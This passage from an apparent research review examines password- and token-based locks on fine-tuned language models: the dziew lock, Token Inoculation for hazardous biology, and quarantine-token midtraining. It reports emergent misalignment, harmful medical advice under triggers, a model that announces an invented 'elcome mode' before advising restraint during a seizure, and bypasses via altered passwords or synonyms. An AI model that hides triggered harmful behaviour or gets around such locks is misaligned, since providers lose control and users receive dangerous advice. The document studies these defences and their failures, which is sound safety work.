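The clean examples under the inoculation prompt weaken the trait when the password is missing, but the correct password still elicits it as strongly as before. Anyone who obtains the password therefore gets a model that behaves worse than one trained on the same examples without a lock, in which the clean examples would have slightly diluted the trait.

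### The password without the request

The last column of the table shows the scores for *dziew* with a helpful-assistant prompt, the combination that never occurs in training. The medical model scores 55.3, compared with 25.0 under an ordinary prompt without the password. Sycophancy rises from 24.1 to 45.7 and poetic style from 14.4 to 29.9. In the French and extreme-sports models, the password alone has little or no effect. The financial score rises from 20.8 to 30.0, but the estimates are too uncertain to say whether the increase is real.

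The missing examples probably explain this partial activation. Many clean examples contain a request for the trait without the correct password, which teaches the model to require the password. No example teaches it to require the request as well, so a model that shows the trait whenever *dziew* appears fits the training data just as well as one that requires both.

A simple model makes the gap easier to see. Suppose that the trait appears whenever the following score is above zero:

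s = b + αI + βP

Here I is 1 if the inoculation prompt is present and 0 otherwise, and P is defined the same way for the correct password. The constants b, α and β come from training. Both sets of constants below fit the examples.

| Constants | Request and password | Request only | Neither | Password only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4, α = 1, β = 7 | 4 | −3 | −4 | 3 |
| b = −9, α = 6, β = 7 | 4 | −3 | −9 | −2 |

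In both rows, the trait appears when the request and the password are both present, and doesn't appear when the password is missing. The rows differ only when the password is present without the request, which produces the trait in the first row but not in the second. The difference depends on how much the request contributes. Real models are far more complicated, so this illustrates why the training data don't determine the outcome, but it doesn't explain why the French model differs from the medical one.

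An obvious remedy is to include clean examples that pair the correct password with an ordinary prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues do not report testing this. They say the method concentrates the behaviour on the password, but do not claim that it strictly requires both the password and the request. The difference hardly matters for a provider who keeps the password out of every request, but if the token appeared by accident, the medical model could give dangerous advice to someone who had not asked for it.

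### Emergent misalignment

The lock also affects behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Dymkiewicz and colleagues asked the three harmful-advice models the same 48 general questions as before, 25 times each. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were harmful.

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | Correct password | No password | Strongest alternative | Matched control | Correct password, ordinary prompt |
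|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 3.3% | 76.8% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 66.6% | 15.6% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 7.1% | 49.6% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| Medical advice | 4.0% | 71.0% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 58.6% | 25.0% |

With the password, the models are at least as misaligned as those that had ordinary fine-tuning on almost entirely mixed data. Those models gave harmful answers 76.0%, 33.9% and 59.9% of the time under a helpful-assistant prompt. The lock therefore limits the broader misalignment to prompts with the password but does not reduce it there. Some of the harmful answers given with the password may simply follow the prompt, which asks for harmful advice, but the same prompt with a wrong password has a much smaller effect.

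Without the password, the extreme-sports model gives fewer harmful answers than it did before fine-tuning. The financial and medical models give more, at 13.6% and 14.6%. Models trained only on clean answers had similar rates of 17.4% and 11.7% under an ordinary prompt, so the increase is not clear evidence that the locked misalignment is appearing without the password. The financial figures also leave out most of the answers, because only 281 to 499 of 1,200 were coherent enough to count, depending on the run and the prompt.

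Dilution doesn't fully explain the difference between the locked models and their controls here. The extreme-sports model's rate is nearly twice its control's, although only 9% of the responses under the control's inoculation prompt were clean. Emergent misalignment may not vary in proportion to the share of harmful examples, or the password may strengthen it in some other way.

The password alone again works best for medical advice. Under an ordinary prompt, adding *dziew* raises the rate of harmful answers from 12.2% to 25.0%. The increase is smaller for financial advice, from 11.0% to 15.6%, and negligible for extreme sports.

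### The effect on ordinary use

Most users would never see the password, so the locked model also has to be useful without it. The next table compares the locked models with their controls under the helpful-assistant prompt, with no password for either.

| Undesired trait | Desired trait: locked | Desired: control | Undesired trait: locked | Undesired: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 98.6 | 99.2 | 24.1 | 28.0 |
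| Capital letters | 74.4 | 68.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Poetic style | 82.7 | 80.9 | 14.4 | 17.8 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 83.7 | 82.0 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Financial advice | 81.5 | 81.9 | 20.8 | 38.2 |
| Medical advice | 89.5 | 88.3 | 25.0 | 36.0 |

The locked models show the desired trait about as strongly as their controls, except the French model, which shows it more strongly. All of them show less of the undesired trait, though the difference for capitals could be due to chance. The largest drop is 17.4 points, for financial advice.

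The lock looks better in this comparison than it would against ordinary stratified training. For both the locked model and its control, 30% of the clean examples were moved to the inoculation prompt, leaving about 876 under ordinary prompts instead of 1,250. That may be why the financial control scores 38.2, compared with 17.4 for the stratified financial model. The password seems to make up for most of this loss. A rare token separates mixed from clean examples more sharply than an English sentence can, because ordinary prompts often share words or structure with the sentence.

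Averaged over the six cases, the locked models score 18.8 for the undesired trait in ordinary use, compared with 17.0 for the stratified models. The desired trait is about as strong as with stratified training. In these experiments, then, the lock restricts access to the undesired trait without making ordinary behaviour much worse, but it doesn't improve that behaviour.

### A reserved token as the password

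Developers set aside reserved tokens, like those in the Cedar model's password, for future use. Text doesn't normally contain them, so they avoid the problem with Polish words. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried the first of Llama 3.1's reserved tokens in place of *dziew*.

An unused token may have no useful embedding, and the LoRA training in these experiments did not change embeddings. The researchers therefore set the password token's embedding to the average of the model's existing embeddings and kept it fixed, so everything the model learned about the token was in the LoRA weights.

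They tested only the poetic-style case, with a single training run. The table compares it with the three runs that used *dziew*.

| Condition | Reserved token | *dziew* |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt, correct password | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Inoculation prompt, no password | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| Strongest alternative | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary prompt, correct password | 20.0 | 29.9 |
| Desired trait in ordinary use | 85.9 | 82.7 |

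The reserved token worked about as well as *dziew*. Wrong passwords gave scores between 9.3 and 13.4, compared with 7.1 for the original model under an ordinary prompt. The altered forms, in capitals and full-width letters, scored 12.8 and 14.9, and neither contained the reserved token. The token's lower score with an ordinary prompt is promising, but one run can't show whether reserved tokens are generally less likely to work alone.

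The pilot shows that a password doesn't need any earlier meaning, or even an embedding of its own from pre-training. But poetic style is a mild trait, and nobody has reported the same test on the harmful-advice models, where a provider would have more reason to use a reserved token.

### An independent test

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the *dziew* lock on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Africa and Holmes trained each model on extreme-sports and financial advice, with historical background as the desired trait. The paper proposes a competing method, so they had an interest in finding the lock's weaknesses, but they followed the original design closely.

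The table shows how dangerous the models' advice was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the most effective wrong or altered password and how far it raised the score above that of the model before fine-tuning.

| Advice | Model | Correct password | No password | Largest increase without the exact password | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sports | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.140 | 0.300 | Square brackets |
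| Extreme sports | Gemma | 0.728 | 0.368 | 0.546 | Square brackets |
| Extreme sports | OLMo | 0.648 | 0.501 | 0.364 | A wrong password |
| Finance | Qwen | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.175 | Capitals |
| Finance | Gemma | 0.525 | 0.121 | 0.321 | Capitals |
| Finance | OLMo | 0.274 | 0.203 | 0.140 | Full-width letters |

Africa and Holmes count a lock as valid if the correct password raises the danger score by at least 0.10. Five of the six locks met that standard, all except the one on OLMo's financial model, but the size of the increase varied greatly. In the sports case, the password raised Qwen's score from 0.140 to 0.820 but OLMo's only from 0.501 to 0.648, because OLMo's model already gave dangerous advice without it.

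The lock made the English request much less effective. When Africa and Holmes typed the sports inoculation prompt or close variants of it without a password, then asked general questions, the locked models gave misaligned answers 2.8% to 4.6% of the time. Stratified models without a password did so 12.2% to 32.1% of the time.

The locks were weak against strings that resembled or replaced the password, at least one of which made each locked model give more dangerous advice than the original model. Altered passwords mostly failed in the earlier results, but part of the difference is in how the behaviour was measured. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared the alternatives mainly with the correct password, which made the remaining behaviour look small. Compared with the scores before fine-tuning, their strongest alternatives raised harmful advice by about 0.16 for finance and 0.14 for extreme sports,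 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Holmes's financial results for Qwen and OLMo are close to this, while their sports results are much worse.

The training may explain some of the rest. Africa and Holmes used newer models and a learning rate one tenth as high, which may have given the models less time to learn to distinguish *dziew* from similar strings. Neither team tested this by varying the learning rate. A developer can't assume that a lock that works in one model will work in another, even with the same password and proportions of examples.

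The two studies also found different effects on the desired trait. In the sports test, Africa and Holmes's locked Gemma model included historical background in 65.5% of its answers, compared with 77.0% for the stratified model. For OLMo the figures were 44.0% and 48.5%, and for Qwen they were 97.0% and 96.2%. The smaller number of clean examples under ordinary prompts could explain the losses, since those examples teach the model to show the desired trait in normal use. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made the same change without a similar loss, so the size of the loss probably depends on how readily a model learns the trait. OLMo, for instance, included historical background in only 49.5% of its answers even after fine-tuning without inoculation.

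## Marking hazardous knowledge with a token during pre-training

The *dziew* locks control how a model answers. A token can also control whether a model reveals what it knows about a dangerous subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes such a lock, developed at NAVER AI Lab, the research group of a South Korean internet company. The method, Token Inoculation, makes a model refuse hazardous biology questions unless the provider adds a special token.

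Hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with the biology that doctors and vaccine researchers use, so a model trained to refuse hazardous questions tends to refuse harmless ones too. Unlearning, which edits the weights to destroy particular knowledge, tends to damage related knowledge. Lee and colleagues instead keep the knowledge and train the model to either refuse or answer the same question, depending only on whether the token is present.

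### Which sentences get the token

The lock begins with continued pre-training, in which a finished model is trained again to predict the next token of ordinary documents. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 general documents and 5,000 biology documents. The biology documents came with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP has expert-curated multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, 2026).

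Lee and colleagues gave every sentence in the biology documents a hazard score. They started from two lists of keywords, one for laboratory manipulation and one for clinical medicine and public health. They sampled 1,000 sentences that matched each list, left out any that matched both, and used a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector. If μ_lab and μ_clin are the average vectors of the two groups, the hazard axis is

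a = (μ_lab − μ_clin) / ‖μ_lab − μ_clin‖,

and a sentence with vector e has the score

h = (e · a) / ‖e‖.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the sentence and the axis, so it lies between −1 and 1. Every sentence that scored above a threshold t got the token directly in front of it. The main experiments used t = 0.15, which marked 40.5% of the sentences.

The score measures how much a sentence reads like laboratory work, which is only loosely related to danger. In one paper about treating multiple sclerosis, the marked sentences include a declaration that two people hold a patent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method marks harmless passages. They expect a language model judging each sentence would be more accurate, but running it over a whole pre-training corpus would take a lot of compute.

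The threshold for marking sentences strongly affects the results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the main model, marking 86% of the sentences cut accuracy on hazardous questions to 4.1%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 53.6% to 24.3%. Marking only 25% left hazardous accuracy at 40.7%. Marking 40.5% gave 17.9% on hazardous questions and 48.2% on virology. Lee and colleagues think that broad marking ties the token to biology in general, so the refusals spread to harmless biology.

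As with *dziew*, the training error leaves out the token. Otherwise the model would learn to produce it before hazardous sentences and could unlock itself. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes an earlier method that depends on the model predicting such a token. The method scatters a warning token through unsafe training text, and when the model is in use, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to produce the token.

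### Teaching the answer and the refusal

After the marked documents, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three kinds of example.

| Questions | Examples | Token | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, common sense and school science | 7,089 | Absent | Ordinary answer |
| Hazardous biology | 2,000 | Directly before the answer | The answer |
| Hazardous biology | 500 | Absent | Refusal |

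A language model wrote the hazardous questions from the biology documents, and the researchers kept those with a hazard score of at least 0.15. The 500 questions with refusals are among the 2,000 with answers, so the model sees each of the 500 with both an answer and a refusal. The training error again excludes the token.

These examples include no harmless biology above school level, so the model has to extrapolate when it gets a university-level question about virology. When Lee and colleagues adapted the method to cybersecurity, they added 2,979 harmless security questions because they expected the model to refuse too often without them.

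In a chat, the position directly before the answer is the start of the assistant's turn. The provider's software assembles the input and can put any token there, whereas users normally control only their own turn. Normally, then, only the provider can use the token to unlock answers, and a user who types it into a question usually still gets a refusal. When the provider inserted it, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4% on the hazardous questions, about the same as the 79.2% it scored before training, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

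Marking the documents before fine-tuning seems to make the lock more reliable than fine-tuning alone. Models trained without the marking kept their virology knowledge but suppressed hazardous answers only partly, and their results varied more between runs. The marking also made the token's internal effect somewhat more specific to hazardous questions. With both stages, adding the token shifted the model's internal state 18% more on hazardous questions than on general exam questions, compared with 6% more with fine-tuning alone.

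The new token also needs a starting embedding. For the Qwen models, the average embedding of 14 existing special tokens worked. This failed on Llama 3.1, so the researchers instead averaged the embeddings of eight biology words, which they also used for Phi-4. A provider may therefore have to adjust the method for each model family.

### Accuracy on hazardous and ordinary questions

The next table compares the lock with refusal training and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Refusal training uses the same kinds of ordinary and refusal examples as the lock but no hazardous answers. WMDP-Bio is the hazardous biology test, and lower scores are better. The MMLU figure is a weighted average of scores on exam questions in biology, virology and subjects outside science. Scores for all the trained models are averages of three runs.

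| Model | WMDP-Bio: before | Token | Refusal training | RMU | MMLU: before | Token | Refusal training | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 17.9% | 1.9% | 22.9% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 47.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 26.4% | 1.8% | 33.5% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 42.1% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 28.0% | 63.9% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8% | 30.2% | 5.8% | 37.0% | 71.9% | 56.2% | 42.4% | 51.6% |
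| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 22.1% | 7.5% | 29.7% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 59.5% | 52.0% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, refusal training suppressed hazardous answers almost completely but lowered the model's MMLU score by 32 points, compared with 5.5 points for the lock. RMU reduced the model to guessing on the hazardous-knowledge questions. It scored 22.9%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The locked model scored lower, at 17.9%, because it refused, and a refusal counts as an incorrect answer. The difference in scores therefore doesn't support Lee and colleagues' claim that RMU leaves more of the hazardous material intact.

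The same problem affects the combined score that Lee and colleagues use to rank the methods. Let S be the share of hazardous accuracy that training removed and U the share of virology accuracy that remains. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

F = 2SU / (S + U).

For the locked model, S = 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77 and U = 48.2/53.6 = 0.90, so F is 0.83. An ideal unlearning method, which left the model guessing on hazardous questions and did no other damage, would score only 0.81 (S = 0.68, U = 1). The score is therefore higher for a model that refuses hazardous questions than for one that doesn't know the answers. The lock still has a real advantage over RMU, whose score of 0.69 implies that it kept only about two thirds of the model's virology accuracy.

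The MMLU average can also hide losses in individual subjects. In a separate chat-format test without the token, the locked Qwen2.5-14B answered 66.4% of general biology questions correctly, down from 89.6% before training, and refused 20.4% of them. Its accuracy on subjects outside science rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, which would offset much of the biology loss in an average.

Results on the other models were mixed. The paper's abstract reports "near 18%" accuracy on hazardous questions and 93% of the original MMLU score retained for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both figures fit Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama 3.1 answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions correctly and kept only 78% of its MMLU score. The smallest Qwen model also kept 78%, and RMU preserved more of the score.

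The lock had the highest combined score on all five models, though some of the differences could be due to chance. On Phi-4, for example, the lock scored 0.794 and refusal training scored 0.761, but the standard deviation across the three refusal training runs was 0.156. Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same combined score, so all the methods may score lower on new questions.

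The cybersecurity version had a similar trade-off. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 49.5% to 10.9%, while accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions fell from 83.0% to 69.0%.

### When the model has to write its answer

Multiple-choice tests hide an important difference between refusing and answering wrongly, because a wrong written answer, unlike a wrong letter, may still contain dangerous details. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the answer options and had a language model grade the written responses. Three language models also checked for actionable detail, and a response counted as containing it if any of the three found some. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-14B and includes NPO, another unlearning method.

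| Training | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: incorrect | Hazardous: actionable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

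The unlearned models almost never refused, and their mistakes were not always harmless. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered actionable, 38.7% of RMU's responses contained actionable detail, compared with 8.5% for the locked model and 88.7% for the original. These results are better evidence for the lock than the multiple-choice scores, which don't distinguish between harmless and harmful wrong answers. Refusal training led to even fewer responses with actionable detail than the lock, but reduced virology performance more.

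The locked model refused 30.1% of the virology questions, or about 50 of 166, while the original refused none. Accuracy fell by only 4.8 percentage points, so the original would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong. Even so, a student asking an ordinary virology question would be refused nearly a third of the time. Each row also comes from a single run. The researchers retrained the lock and the refusal model for written answers but tested the unlearned models without retraining them.

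### Does knowing the answer make refusal more precise?

Lee and colleagues claim more broadly that a model refuses more precisely the better it can answer the questions it has to refuse. They first examined the model's internal state just before it responded to multiple-choice questions. The main direction of variation in these states ran roughly from typical virology questions to typical hazardous ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

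At any given position along this direction, the model with refusal training refused virology and hazardous questions at the same rate. The locked model refused up to 100% of hazardous questions, but only about a third of the virology questions nearest to them. Overall, it refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, while the model with refusal training refused 97. The locked model's refusals must therefore have depended on something besides how close a question was to the hazardous subject. Lee and colleagues think they depended on the answer the model would otherwise have given.

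To test this, they varied how many of the 2,000 marked answers were correct, from 30% to 100% in five steps. Everything else stayed the same. They trained five models at each step and excluded one outlier, which left 24. They then measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU / refusal rate on WMDP-Bio),

which is 0 if the model refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. On the written answers in the table above, for example, virology refusals give the locked model 1 − 30.1/87.9 = 0.66 and the refusal-trained model 0.49.

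Models trained on a higher share of correct answers were more accurate on hazardous questions when the token was present. The more accurate models also tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Selectivity ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 when 30% of the training answers were correct and from 0.55 to 0.70 when at least 75% were.

The trend supports the claim, but it doesn't show that knowledge is the cause. All 24 models started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned the hazardous material. Training on wrong answers may have taught them only to answer wrongly after the token, much as the password-locked models of 2024 learned to fail at problems they could solve. Accuracy with the token would then measure the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Wrong answers also make the training data noisier, which could harm selectivity for reasons unrelated to knowledge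 of biology.

The correlation also relies on each model's measured accuracy, although the researchers controlled only the share of correct answers. In a version with answers several sentences long, they report a correlation of 0.68 with measured accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned share, over 15 models. With one-sentence answers, the trend had the same direction but could be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09).

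Training a model with marked answers may matter more than whether those answers are correct. The refusal-trained model refused 58% of the multiple-choice virology questions, so its selectivity on virology was at most 0.42. Nearly all the models trained with marked answers seem to have reached at least 0.42, even when most of those answers were wrong.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a more direct test by comparing models that never learned the material with models that did. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical tokens from the pre-training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest ones to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The models without medical knowledge refused new medical questions twice as often as ordinary models, with no notable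 increase in refusals of general questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it has seen from one it has not. The same models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This may reconcile the two studies, because separating hazardous biology from virology is a finer distinction than separating medicine from everything else, and knowing the subject may help only with fine distinctions. The removal method also matters, since the model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones when Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead of individual tokens.

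### Whom the lock is meant to stop

Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights private and controls both the tokenizer and the software that serves the model. The attacker sees only the output tokens and their scores. This threat model excludes anyone who holds the weights and any customer who can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on a few good answers unlocked the password-locked models of 2024, but Lee and colleagues do not test this attack on their own lock.

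Developers who plan to release a model's weights need to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes doing this by filtering text on dual-use topics out of the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering is also harder to reverse than unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token removal, a form of filtering, as to undo the unlearning method RMU. But a filtered model lacks the knowledge authorised experts need, so a provider would have to train a separate model for them.

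Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to avoid this, developed with AE Studio. The method adds a group of extra neurons for each dangerous subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. The provider can then delete the group for the public and keep it for experts. In models of up to five billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering, including against an attacker who fine-tuned the model. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge. The method also must be used from the start of pre-training.

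Token Inoculation takes less compute to try because it starts from a finished model, but Lee and colleagues count this as a limitation. They have not tested marking during pre-training from scratch, and the timing could matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines measures that include the warning token from *Safety Pretraining*. Ordinary text generation was safest when the measures began partway through pre-training, while generation with the special search was safest when they began at the start.

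Lee and colleagues also tested the defence only against simple attacks, in which someone types the token. They call for tests against adaptive attackers before anyone treats the token as a robust security mechanism.

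## Locking behaviour behind newly learned words

The *dziew* lock still depends partly on English, because the password appears inside a sentence that names the undesired trait. A trainer could avoid English by using a new token as the whole prompt. However, Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless marker did not prevent emergent misalignment, so the token probably needs a meaning before the model sees the harmful examples. In 2026, two teams tried to give a token meaning in very different ways, both drawing on neologism learning, a method for teaching a language model new words.

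### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed the method to name concepts that existing words don't cover. A developer adds a token to the model's vocabulary, uses it in otherwise ordinary prompts and trains its embedding. The existing weights stay frozen, so the model's output is unchanged whenever the new token is absent.

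Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They added the sentence "Give me a [new word] answer." to 700 questions. Each question came with a chosen response, which showed the concept that the word should stand for, and a rejected response, which was the model's usual kind of answer. Training looks for the embedding that minimises

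E[L(x, y_c, y_r)],

where x is the question with the new word in it, y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and E is the average over the training examples. The loss L falls as y_c becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to y_r.

For six of the seven concepts tested, including flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers, the new word moved the model at least 95% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. For the seventh, long answers, it moved the model 36% of the way.

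The new word is just another way to ask for flattery, which the frozen model could already produce, so the word does not yet lock the behaviour. To build a lock, a trainer must then fine-tune the model on the undesired behaviour with the new word as the trigger.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that the model could often describe its new word in English, although nobody had trained it to. Putting these descriptions into prompts in place of the word closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the word itself. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms Gemma gave was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. A trigger that users can't type can therefore have substitutes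 that they can type, including some that no person would think of, and a good test of a lock has to look for them.

### Giving a token its meaning in midtraining

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to give a token its meaning. Midtraining is extra training on text, after pre-training and before the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In this paper, midtraining changed all the model's weights, so the model could learn about the token as it would learn about anything else it reads.

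The trigger is called the quarantine token. The documents describe a mode in which researchers deliberately bring out harmful behaviour to study it, while the same AI behaves well everywhere else. In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights, which can be signs of a heart attack. The AI suggests rest, ibuprofen and ice. A researcher's note adds that outside the mode the AI would have told the user to contact emergency services.

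The training documents covered three topics: risky advice, AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, and AI systems that help malicious users. For variety, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list 500 harmful behaviours for each topic and 100 kinds of document, such as chat logs. Hermes 4 70B then wrote documents of these kinds featuring the behaviours. The main model learned from an equal mix of the three topics.

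The team started from the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

1. Midtraining on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of old pre-training text, which helps the model keep what it already knows.
2. Fine-tuning on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the token.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations with harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, all under system prompts that contain the token.

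The prompts in the last stage had 64 different wordings, such as "You are an AI assistant operating in [token] mode," so the token was the main thing they had in common. The team also made versions of the harmful answers in German, capitals, verse and Shakespearean English, to see whether a harmless trait would carry over to prompts without the token.

The training error left out the token, as with the *dziew* lock. A version that learned to predict the token was markedly less safe when the token was absent, and O'Brien and colleagues do not know why.

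The table shows how often the finished models gave misaligned responses without the token. The first column of results covers new requests for advice, and the second averages six broader tests, including questions about the model's goals and requests for forbidden help.

| Model | System prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, same fine-tuning prompts | "You are an AI assistant." | 49% | 41% |
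| Midtrained | "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained | "You are an AI assistant in simulation mode." | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained | "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode." | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained | "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." | 51% | 37% |

Midtraining cut both kinds of misalignment by more than half under the plain prompt. When the researchers put the token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to roughly the level seen in the model without midtraining under the same prompt. The behaviour was therefore still in the weights. The harmless styles were common without the token and only slightly more common with it, so the token controlled the harmful behaviour much more than the styles.

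### Which stage ties the behaviour to the token

Three further models suggest that the fine-tuning on harmful advice created this link between the token and misalignment. The researchers midtrained one on documents in which the token made the AI relate every question to baking, another on documents in which it made the AI bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, and the third on documents in which it changed nothing. After the same fine-tuning, adding the token raised misalignment in these models to about the same level as in the others, even though none of the documents had connected the token with harm.

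The topic of the documents did affect what happened without the token. Documents on harmless topics lowered harmful advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13, while documents on unsafe behaviour lowered them by about 32 and 20. It is hard to tell what produced the smaller benefit, because the comparison model had neither the documents nor the new token. Its tokenizer split the token's name into several ordinary pieces. Having a distinct token could explain part of the improvement, whatever the documents said about it.

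The token's meaning mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the team rewarded models for giving dangerous advice. The mix of three unsafe topics kept misalignment close to zero in every run when the token was absent. A single unsafe topic only slowed the spread of misalignment, and the harmless topics failed to contain it. Ordinary inoculation prompting also failed in at least one run.

Some models in these experiments produced another kind of trigger by writing that they were in a special mode before giving bad advice. One model, answering a question about a seizure, wrote that it was in "elcome mode" and then recommended holding the person down. The models could not write the quarantine token, so they wrote invented names instead. The researchers stopped rewarding such answers so that they could study what the models had learned about the token in midtraining, separately from the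 effect of announcing a mode in the answer.

### Why the quarantine token leaked

The three cues in the table contain no new token, yet all brought back much of the behaviour. The word "quarantine" worked best, even though the team had banned it from the documents except in the token's name, which the tokenizer turned into a single new token. Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all the prompts gave the same low rates of 0% and 2%, so the cues worked only because of that stage.

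There are two likely reasons. The documents describe a controlled setting for dangerous behaviour, which is close in meaning to a quarantine or a sandbox. The cues also reuse a sentence from some of the fine-tuning prompts with one word changed. Testing an unrelated word in the same sentence would have helped to separate these explanations, but all three cues were related in meaning.

After reinforcement learning, English synonyms for the token also brought the behaviour back in many cases, as did prompts that denied being in the token's mode. The strength of the effect varied widely between runs. Explaining the token carefully in advance therefore did not prevent the failure that Dubiński and colleagues had found with inoculation prompts, in which a prompt with the opposite meaning can still trigger the behaviour.

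Midtraining worked best with 300 million tokens of documents. It had little effect with 10 million, and with 1.8 billion the rate of harmful advice rose to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training a model on so many descriptions of bad behaviour may start to teach it the behaviour without the condition attached to it. Settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model also did not transfer reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

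Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 wordings of a request for harmful advice, did better overall than O'Brien and colleagues' method. The model gave harmful advice less often and showed about the same amount of broader misalignment, and the harmless styles carried over better. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method is at best an addition to inoculation prompting.

### Defining a word by pairs of answers

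Africa and Holmes, whose test of the *dziew* lock is described above, give a token its meaning in a narrower way. (Africa also worked on the midtraining study.) Like neologism learning, their method, neologism inoculation prompting, keeps the model frozen while learning the word. The word gets its meaning from the difference between good and bad answers.

The researchers collected about 1,000 requests for each task. Every request x has an answer y⁺ that shows the undesired trait and an answer y⁻ that does not. Both respond to the same request, so they differ mainly in the trait. The next table shows the six forms of question they made from these pairs.

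| Form | What the model sees | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | One answer, with a request to name its distinctive behaviour | The new word for y⁺, an ordinary word for y⁻ |
| Recognition | One answer, with a question about whether it contains the new word's behaviour | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Two answers, with a question about which contains more of it | A or B |
| Counterfactual | y⁺, with three possible changes to it | The change that would remove the behaviour |
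| Description | One answer, with a request for a one-sentence description | For y⁺, a sentence that uses the new word |
| Directive | The request x, followed by "Give me a [new word] answer." | y⁺ |

Hewitt and colleagues had used only the directive form. In a pilot on smaller Qwen models, the models failed to recognise the trait from the word in 11 of 12 tests when words were trained that way, but succeeded in 17 of 18 runs when words were trained on questions. The pilot tested the words as names for a trait, so its results don't necessarily show how well they would lock behaviour.

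Naming and description require the model to write the new word, so the word needs two rows of numbers. The input row, e_z, is its embedding. The output row, u_z, determines how probable the model considers the word as the next token. Both start as copies of the rows for "thing", and they are the only numbers that change during this stage. Training minimises

L(e_z, u_z) = − E[log p(a | q)] + λ Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)².

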